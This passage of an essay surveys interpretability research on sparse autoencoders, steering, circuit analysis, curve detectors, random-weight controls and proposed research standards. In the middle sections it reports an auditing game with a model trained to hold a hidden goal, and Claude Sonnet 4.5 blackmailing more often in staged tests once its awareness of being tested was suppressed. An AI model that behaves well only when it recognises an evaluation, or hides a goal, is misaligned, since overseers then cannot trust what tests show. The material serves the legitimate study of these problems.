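The failed prediction is hard to interpret. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even an ideal dictionary would have no short description of it. Accidental patterns may also have their own dictionary items, in which case limiting the probe to a few items wouldn't exclude them. After the experiment, the researchers were no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should have won.

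Researchers who ask DeepMind's question about proxies should therefore also ask, before running the experiment, whether failure would change their minds, and write down why. The DeepMind team didn't treat its own result as decisive. It gave more weight to the disappointing results that several groups had reported on different tasks, since if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool, mainly for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

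### Steering against prompting

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. To make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, researchers can find a direction in its activity that represents the bridge and add that direction while the model writes. They can also just ask the model to mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for 500 concepts on two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

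Another language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but a 0 on any question makes the overall score 0. This matters because stronger steering usually brings in more of the concept but makes the model worse at following instructions. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

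They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, using the same kind of score as in the harmful intent experiment. The table shows some of the averages.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Training a small set of extra weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
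| SAE item chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The third method averages the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and over texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other. It takes almost no computation, yet it beat SAEs at both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words was better at detection than SAE items chosen by their labels.

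The labels seem to cause much of the problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE item, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, although its steering score fell slightly. They acknowledge that their automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which explains at least part of the poor result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for dictionary items that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each item. With these changes, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still did worse than prompting.

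This is an improvement, but narrower than the comparison with LoRA suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier work, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also kept only the best matches, so they showed that some dictionary items steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good item for a concept somebody needs.

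In Jørgensen and Hansen's results, SAEs almost caught up with prompting at getting the concept into the text, so the remaining gap must come mostly from fluency and following instructions. This fits their description of steering as controlled damage to the model. They expect steering to be less useful in products than in research, where it can help confirm what an item represents.

### A planted goal and a suspicious zero

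Detecting a known concept and mentioning a bridge are both tasks where people know in advance what they want. A safety team may instead need to find a goal that it doesn't know a model has. To practise this, Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Because the goal was planted, their conclusions could be checked against a known answer.

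Google DeepMind counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs and considers the game a good proxy for understanding what goes on inside a model. But it notes that the researchers had access to a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to plant the goal. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious text, and DeepMind doubts that this would work on a model whose hidden goal had arisen by itself. Anyone who uses the game to argue for SAEs should first test how well a simple text search performs.

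A few months later, Anthropic faced a similar problem as it prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its existing tests included staged emails that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to DeepMind's account, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. This was at least partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

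Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Researchers can build a steering vector by recording the model's activity on two prompts that differ in whether they call a scenario real or fictional, then calculating the difference in activity. They can then subtract the "fictional" vector while the model takes the test. When the team suppressed the awareness this way, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 percent.

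Tim Hua, who worked on a related project, reports that the team steered with SAE features as well as with contrasting prompts. DeepMind says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite the work researchers had put into SAEs. SAEs may still have been useful for noticing the problem. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active while the model read the blackmail emails.

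The 8 percent doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The vector may contain something related to misalignment as well as to tests, so subtracting it could cause some of the bad behaviour. DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The rise from 0 to 8 percent doesn't show whether those vectors only stopped the model from talking about its suspicions or whether the successful vector did something extra.

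There was good reason to distrust the 0 percent anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, said it couldn't rule out that the low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". A similar problem arose with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model often wrote that it recognised them.

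The problem has continued in newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. This had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Researchers therefore still need a method for suppressing awareness of tests, and they can compare methods on each new model.

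### How strong a test each result passed

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to check an explanation of what part of a network does. It ranks competitive success on real tasks highest but doesn't rank all the others. The table compares this list with cases from interpretability.

| Way to check an explanation | Example | Outcome |
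|---|---|---|
| Predict activity, or the effect of changing it | Replacing Texas with California in a language model | The model answered "Sacramento" |
| Predict or explain unusual failures | Sticking a label reading "iPod" on an apple | The model classified the apple as an iPod |
| Build a replacement part by hand | Curve detectors in an image model | Handmade parts could stand in for the originals |
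| Compare with a known answer | The auditing game | Researchers could extract the hidden goal, though text search may explain part of the success |
| Reach a practical goal | Suppressing awareness of tests in Sonnet 4.5 | Measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 percent |
| Reach it better than the alternatives do | Detecting harmful intent, steering in AxBench | SAEs lost to simpler methods |

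Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability methods to be compared fairly, on tasks that researchers haven't picked to suit their own method. Without such comparisons, they argue, researchers will tend to develop methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best cases. When they wrote, these comparisons were still fairly uncommon, and the existing ones hadn't shown interpretability tools to be consistently useful.

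The Sonnet 4.5 audit is near the top of the list. It dealt with a real problem in a commercial model, and the steering vector did at least as well as SAEs. DeepMind can't think of a method it would expect to do better, but it is sure that better ones exist. The audit is better evidence for steering than for interpretability in the strict sense, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour with a very incomplete understanding of how it worked. DeepMind sees that as an advantage.

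A method can also pass a test near the top without passing those lower down. A linear probe may detect harmful requests almost perfectly even if the model does not use the pattern the probe found. The probe would still work as a detector, but it would be little help to someone who wants to know why the model complied with a harmful request.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Each printed value gives a little information, but together they can suggest a misleading picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks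 full understanding would help most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, such as when it may be scheming.

He also wants knowledge that lasts longer than current models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will fail again. In the same way, a safety team that doesn't know why its steering vector works can't tell which change in the next model will make the vector fail. DeepMind's response to this kind of worry is that the first really dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. Both sides are guessing about future systems, with little evidence so far.

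Gao thinks researchers can measure the programme's progress by how faithful their explanations are to the model. If they claim that a small circuit produces some behaviour, they can disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. If they claim to know when a feature is active, they can replace its real activity with the activity their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Both tests have stricter and looser versions, and every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest ones that Gao and his colleagues can devise.

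A test on which everything scores zero can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use looser tests and gradually tighten them. This creates a bad incentive, because a group may work hard to pass a stricter test and end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one. In response, Gao argues that the field should give more credit for rigour.

As an example of progress, Gao compares two sets of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model chooses the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. They didn't try to explain the model's other main components, the MLP layers. Gao's group has found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says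 that a person can often understand one fully in a day.

The newer circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. Researchers can disable part of a model by replacing its activity with an average. If they average over sentences like the one they are studying, the average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, which may help the model complete the task. Gao's group removed more of this help by averaging over the model's general training text instead.

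The comparison has a large gap, which Gao points out in a footnote. His group trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers explained a model that nobody had designed to be readable. Some of the improvement must come from studying models that are easier to understand. Gao guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models. Until someone does this, his results show that a network can perform such tasks with very simple circuits, but not that ordinary networks contain similar circuits.

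DeepMind's complaint about SAE errors also partly applies to his measures. If a circuit accounts for 60 percent of a model's performance on a task, nobody knows what a safety team could do with it. Faithfulness is still a better measure than how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations, because it tests whether the explanation is enough to produce the behaviour. But we can't tell from a rising score when the explanations will become useful.

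A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that full understanding is probably impossible because a capable model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Even a complete answer to a single question would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for less, the commenter didn't see why he should call it ambitious. Yet the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted the field to continue them, partly because their results may carry over better to very different systems. Google DeepMind doesn't want reverse engineering to stop either, but it thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

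### Whether the comparisons are fair

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting also improves as models do. In AxBench, its average score was 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAEs hardly changed. Interpretability methods could therefore improve every year and still fall further behind prompting.

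Whether this is unfair depends on what the method is for. Someone who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball should just ask it to, and the ease of prompting is no reason to leave it out of the comparison. But someone who suspects that a model is hiding something can't rely on it to follow instructions honestly. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, the researchers could hardly have solved the problem by telling the model that it wasn't in a test, since a test might include the same statement. A baseline should be something people could use in the situation the new method is meant for.

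SAEs also lost to methods that do not depend on the training of chat models. One of these methods just subtracts one average from another, so it is hard to argue that SAEs lost to it because they are new. A better defence is that the simple method used labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE learns its dictionary without any. Learning without labels is an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, which is also where DeepMind finds SAEs most useful. Comparisons can also be unfair for technical reasons. One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* complained that the comparison used the same layer for every task, which could hurt a probe with only a few dictionary items much more than the baselines.

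Another worry is that success with a practical method can make the signal it relies on unreliable. According to one reply to Gao, many practical methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then work to reduce it. If developers train a model until the sign disappears, they may only have taught it to misbehave without producing the sign. They can slow this down by using the sign to choose between models without training on it directly. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead, and might also be harder to fool. This is a good reason to keep some ambitious work going, although nobody has yet shown that such understanding would be harder to fool.

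### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who commented on DeepMind's proposal, objects to planning research around its expected benefits. He thinks open-ended curiosity often drives important discoveries, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest work. Both views may be right, since rare discoveries can matter a great deal. But as with Copernicus, we can't tell from famous successes how often this kind of curiosity leads to important discoveries.

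The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks too many interpretability researchers choose such work because they enjoy it. This is a claim about how researchers currently spend their time, and the team admits it has trouble telling how many are really attempting full reverse engineering.

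The best argument against a strict version of the proposal comes from its own main example. Lindsey's team steered the model towards treating its situation as real use to see what would happen, and then noticed that the model blackmailed people more often. The team hadn't started with the task of correcting the 0 percent. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. This led to the practical question of whether fixing the model's position along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak.

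A firm two-week limit might have ended that project before it produced any findings. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because the team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study each new model, so it is likely to find something interesting. Most groups have neither advantage, but they can still explore first and choose a task later, as DeepMind allows, provided they do eventually choose one.

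For DeepMind, the task can also be a prediction about behaviour that follows from the researchers' explanation and could turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. It doesn't have to be a commercial application or a contest between methods. DeepMind asks for baseline comparisons mainly when researchers claim a better method. When they claim to understand something, it mostly wants them to show that their explanation predicts more than the obvious. Gao's group could do this without giving up its larger goal, for example by using a circuit to write sentences on which the model will make a particular mistake.

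## Evidence and controls for a single explanation

If Gao's group claims that a small circuit explains some behaviour, other researchers can test the claim without first deciding whether the group's method is better than other methods. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed testing such claims the way natural scientists do.

Olah and colleagues had two other proposals in mind. Some researchers with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while some who study how people use computers wanted to test explanations on users. Both would show whether a method is useful, but Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers were learning true things about networks. They suggested studying a network roughly as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could disprove.

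It's hard to make a reliable claim about a whole network, so Olah and colleagues studied circuits, small sets of features together with the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Each claim about a circuit covers very little of the network, but Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break claims about a whole model's behaviour down into claims about circuits.

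Olah and colleagues also saw value in stating a bold claim before knowing whether it is right. In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann claimed that cells are the basic units of living things, which biologists still believe. He also claimed that cells form much as crystals do, which was badly wrong. In the same spirit, Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, though they admitted that their evidence was only anecdotal.

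When critics called their work too qualitative, Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. But a biologist who trusts the microscope still needs to know whether a particular drawing is accurate. Olah and colleagues tried to check their explanation in this way for a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves.

### Seven tests of a curve detector

The neurons are in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly to a different orientation. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that neurons detect things like ears or faces. Curves were only slightly more complex than edges, and easy to draw for experiments.

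*Curve Detectors*, a study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, divides "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: that the neurons respond to the curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations. A test can support one of these claims and provide little evidence about the others, so Olah and colleagues used seven tests.

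| Test | What the researchers did | Error it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image to excite the neuron as much as possible, and got curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that excite the neuron to different degrees | The artificial images are unlike anything the neuron normally responds to |
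| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | The photographs share some other property |
| Joint tuning | Rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the next began | The neurons detect different things, not rotated versions of the same thing |
| Reading the weights | Traced how earlier neurons excite and inhibit the detector | The other tests missed a major second cause |
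| Later use | Checked which later neurons rely on the detector | The rest of the network uses the signal for something unrelated to curves |
| Rebuilding by hand | Chose new weights that should detect curves | The researchers' account leaves out something essential |

Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 3b:379 show clocks. To find out whether it detects clocks or curves, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its activity, by multiplying that neuron's activity by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. They then generated an image that excited the main contributors, and it showed the curves in the photograph.

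Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. Images that excited it strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron responds in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the weak responses were to images in which he had found no curve.

The researchers therefore weighted each response by its strength. Suppose a neuron responds to 90 images without curves at a strength of 10 each, and to two images with curves at a strength of 500 each. Only 2 percent of its responses are to curves, but they make up 1,000 of its total output of 1,900, or 53 percent. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the output by this measure.

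Cammarata and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining 45 percent comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. This explanation is plausible but also convenient, because if researchers blame the label whenever it disagrees with the neuron, no photograph can count against their claim. A better check would have been to have someone who didn't know the hypothesis look for subtle curves, including in images that didn't activate the neuron.

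The drawings are more convincing, because the researchers knew exactly what was in them. Some simple curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line pointed in the direction of its preferred curve, and responded most when the whole angle most resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

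The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the neuron's response by several standard deviations. So the claim "this neuron detects curves" seems to be true, but we can't use it to predict exactly how the neuron will respond to a given curve.

The last three tests in the table use the weights. Earlier neurons that detect small curves excite 3b's curve detectors at each point along the preferred curve, while those with the opposite orientation inhibit them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, though they couldn't explain many small weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the main ideas of this algorithm to build a network by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations.

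The handmade network shows that the algorithm the researchers described can produce responses similar to the original network's. A different algorithm might produce them too, so the researchers' reading of the original weights is also important evidence. The test used drawings, so the unexplained small weights could still matter for photographs.

Together, the seven tests make a strong case, because a wrong explanation that passes one is likely to fail another. But they aren't completely independent. Reading the weights relies on labels for the neighbouring neurons, which could be wrong. The same group also chose the neurons, designed the tests and judged the results.

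### Controls with random weights

None of the seven tests shows how often the researchers would get a similar result where there is nothing to find. To learn that, they need to run the same procedure on a control case that lacks what they claim to have found. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a call for shared standards, recommends trying a method on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights and checking that its results get worse.

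The best-known example is a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting with the upper layers (those nearest the output), and drew the maps again. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps from some methods did change, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed after the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps had looked convincing partly because they traced outlines in the picture, which people also notice.

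In a similar test in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, then used an automatic procedure to label the dictionary items and score the labels. The scores were broadly similar to those for trained transformers.

Readable items from an SAE can be strong evidence that it has found something the model learned, or almost none, depending on how often they also appear in a control model that has learned nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that we think there is a 50 percent chance that the SAE has found something learned, and that if it has, we would see readable items 90 percent of the time. If we would also see them 85 percent of the time in the control, seeing them raises our estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51 percent. If we would see them only 10 percent of the time in the control, the estimate rises to 90 percent.

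A failed control shows that a result isn't good evidence for a particular claim, but the claim may still be true. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so a sparse autoencoder may well find a feature in it that responds to "snake". The label "snake" would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. Features from a trained network might reflect real learning even if they get the same score as features from the random one, so researchers need another test to find out.

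One such test is the Dallas experiment, in which swapping Texas for California made the model answer "Sacramento". A random network would almost never do this, because it contains no information about capitals. The same method can therefore fail a control when researchers use it to count readable features and still produce good evidence when they use it to plan an intervention.

Passing a control doesn't show that an explanation is right. If two kinds of saliency map both change when the model's weights do, we still don't know which is better, or whether either is right. But controls are useful when researchers can't agree on a ranking, because they can rule out some evidence without ranking the rest.

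A control using randomly chosen neurons would strengthen the case for curve detectors. Researchers could put these neurons, including some from an untrained copy of the network, through the same seven tests and have people judge the results without knowing which neurons were the supposed curve detectors. If many of the random neurons also got a neat explanation, the tests would be too easy to pass.

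### Choosing between explanations

Sometimes the evidence seems to support two conflicting explanations. For example, two groups studied how small networks learn a task from abstract algebra and proposed contradictory mechanisms, and both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues report that a third group later found that both explanations were partly correct but couldn't be directly compared because the experiments had used different methods.

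In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that interpretability researchers need general reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could fail.

A record of every calculation in the network meets all four conditions and is perfectly accurate, but it is as complicated as the network and helps nobody understand it. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a list of explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on Bayesian probability, Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, the physicist David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's view that scientists explain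 events by deducing them from general laws.

| Virtue | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives a high probability to the data researchers used to build it | Bayesian, Kuhn |
| Precision | Rules out many possible observations | Bayesian |
| Prior plausibility | Fits what we already know | Bayesian |
| Descriptiveness, power | Accounts well for single observations (descriptiveness concerns actual data, power expected data) | Bayesian |
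| Co-explanation, unification | Accounts for observations better together than one at a time (again, actual and expected data) | Bayesian, Kuhn |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | Kuhn |
| Simplicity | Needs few entities, a short description or a short program | Kuhn |
| Fruitfulness | Gives a high probability to data that weren't available when researchers proposed it | Kuhn |
| Falsifiability | Makes clear, testable predictions | Popper, Deutsch |
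| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if we change its details | Deutsch |
| Lawfulness | Uses general laws or principles | Hempel and Oppenheim |

Most of these have a mathematical definition. Co-explanation, for example, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability an explanation gives to all the observations together to the product of the probabilities it gives to each. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time. An explanation in which they are unrelated gives a probability of 0.25 to both being active, while one in which both respond to the same thing gives 0.5. The second explanation gains log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit of co-explanation each time both are active.

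Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They then rate four approaches by how well each takes the virtues into account:

- **Clustering** groups similar inputs or activity and treats each group alike. Researchers can test the result and make it as simple as they like, but it doesn't give a causal account.
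- **Sparse autoencoders** make testable predictions and use the same dictionary for many inputs. But some items help to rebuild the activity while hardly affecting what the model does, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason.
- **Circuit analysis** does well on causal explanation and falsifiability. It does badly on unification and lawfulness, since researchers usually explain one circuit at a time.
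- **Compact proofs** do best overall. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy, and they prefer explanations that allow a short proof of a high accuracy.

Suppose a model adds two numbers on a clock with 100 hours. We could prove its accuracy by checking all 10,000 pairs of numbers. If we understood the mechanism well enough to treat all pairs with the same sum alike, a compact proof might check only 100 cases, though it would probably guarantee a lower accuracy. A bad explanation would give us a long proof, a weak guarantee or both. Although this approach scores best, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees from it for much larger models, where safety researchers most need them.

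The choice of measure also matters in this framework. SAE researchers usually measure simplicity by the number of active items, which ignores the size of the dictionary. Yet specifying one active item takes about 10 bits if the dictionary has a thousand items and about 20 if it has a million. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead of sparsity, and report that this avoids unwanted feature splitting and provides a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

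It's less clear that simplicity makes an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate simplicity by contrasting Ptolemy's many circles with a Copernican system in which the planets travel in ellipses. But Kepler introduced the ellipses. Copernicus used circles, and in 1543 someone choosing the system with fewer circles for longitude would have chosen Ptolemy's.

### Two virtues applied to the curve detector

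Deutsch uses a Greek myth about the seasons to show what makes an explanation hard to vary. In the myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter is away in the underworld. This predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, which is testable and false. But even before testing it, we can see that other gods with other quarrels would explain winter just as well. The parts of the real explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, can't be swapped in this way.

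Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

We can apply this to the claim that neuron 3b:379 detects curves of a certain orientation, again with invented numbers. Suppose we test the neuron on 100 photographs. Under the claim, its actual response has a probability of 0.9 for most of them but only 0.1 for a few, including one of a spoon. Adding "and it also responds to that spoon" would raise the probability for that photograph to 0.9 and gain log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. But specifying one photograph in 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so adding the exception would lower the score by about 3.5 bits.

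The real neuron also has a slight preference for short lines at right angles to the curve. Suppose adding this to the explanation takes 10 bits and corrects its predictions for five photographs. The gain is about 15.9 bits, so the score rises by about 5.9. By this definition, the original explanation wasn't hard to vary, and we should adopt the longer one.

In practice, we'd have trouble agreeing on those 10 bits. A description is short if we already have words for what it describes. Bushnaq's imaginary investigator, who has never heard of entropy, would need a long list of cases to describe a unit that tracks it, and might reject the correct explanation as too complicated. The score is still useful for rejecting explanations made up of many exceptions, since these are long in almost any vocabulary.

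The curve explanation also does fairly well on fruitfulness. Nobody trained InceptionV1 on the researchers' drawings, yet the neurons responded to them much as curve detectors should. The response to angles is a less obvious consequence, since an angle contains no curve. It would be better evidence if the researchers had predicted it, but *Curve Detectors* presents it as an observation they explained afterward. The curve explanation alone also doesn't predict the large changes in the neurons' responses when a drawing changes in barely visible ways.

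### Proposed standards from 2026

In 2026 researchers made several proposals for turning ideas like these into shared standards. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
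| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide using concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where a model draws information from | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues use "reproducible" to mean that repeating the experiment should give the same result and that the interpretation should also hold for other kinds of input. For example, researchers using SAEs trained on chat data found a feature connected with refusing requests, but the finding didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

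Lee and colleagues also explain why prediction is necessary. Imagine a translation model whose training data mention male doctors but no female doctors or other men. One of its neurons causes it to use masculine words. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which might be harmless. Both explanations fit the training data, so we have to try a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor, where the explanations predict different things.

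Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit SAEs with falsifiability, while Lee and colleagues write "maybe". One reason may be that their standards differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether a method requires testable predictions. Lee and colleagues also want interventions to have consistent effects, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a failed prediction refutes the explanation. A funder who asked only whether SAEs are falsifiable could therefore hear "yes" or "maybe", depending on whom they asked.

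Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for auditing experiments, where researchers would post replications, criticism and negative results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They show why an auditor would need to look at details that don't appear in the headline result. In activation patching, for instance, researchers copy part of a model's activity from one prompt into another and measure how far this restores the correct answer. The choice of measure can change which component looks most important.

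In an invented case with two prompts, component A raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.05 on the first prompt and has no effect on the second. Component B has no effect on the first and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 on the second. Averaging the gains in probability makes B look about six times as important, with 0.15 against 0.025. Averaging the gains in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and that of being wrong) makes A look more important, with 1.98 against 0.69. Both calculations are correct, so the researchers should report both or explain their choice.

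In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research as a whole needs stricter standards than most machine learning because it often has to show that something dangerous won't happen, which good average results can't show. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including reporting failures, matching claims to the evidence and getting independent verification.

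In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations substantively and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie did all the coding. The sample was small, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still below 28 percent.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle and concluded that independent verification scores near zero in every group of papers, but the paper's own table shows three of the four groups averaging between 0.75 and 1 on that principle. Full reporting and accounting for uncertainty score zero in every group. The two studies used different papers and rules, so their results needn't match, but Navaie's conclusion should match the table. A second reader with a checklist might have caught the mismatch.

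These proposals can't replace one another because they apply to different things. Lee and colleagues rate methods, Lan and colleagues would audit experiments, and Navaie's code mostly covers how researchers document and check their claims. A group could follow Navaie's code carefully and still mistake an entropy detector for a warmth detector if everyone who replicated the work tested only warm objects.

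### Whether standards come too soon

Lan and colleagues think it was good for interpretability to start without formal rules, because nobody knew what good practice looked like. They now think researchers have enough experience to begin writing guidelines, provided these set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They don't want anyone to treat a completed checklist as proof that a study is right.

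A guideline can build in an assumption that later turns out to be wrong. Suppose that in 2016 reviewers had required every interpretability paper to give each neuron one clear label. The rule would have seemed rigorous, but it would have discouraged people from reporting polysemantic neurons, which led researchers to the idea of superposition. Some current advice carries a similar risk. Lan and colleagues suggest checking whether a feature responds to every case of the concept it supposedly represents. This is a sensible way to catch absorption, but it assumes the model represents the concept as a single feature, and researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

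Other requirements depend much less on theory. Researchers can report failed attempts, write down predictions in advance and repeat an analysis on a random network, whether they divide networks into neurons, directions or parameter components. The random-network control does assume that the claim is about something the network learned, but most researchers can accept that. It seems reasonable to adopt these requirements early and standardise the units and measures later.

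A small group with a new idea may not be able to pay for an independent replication, so strict requirements would favour large laboratories and established methods. Navaie's code allows for this by requiring less of exploratory work, for which researchers need only label their conjectures, list what they are unsure about and disclose conflicts of interest. The requirements increase if people use a claim to steer a research agenda, and again if they use it to argue that a method makes AI safer or that a system is ready to deploy.

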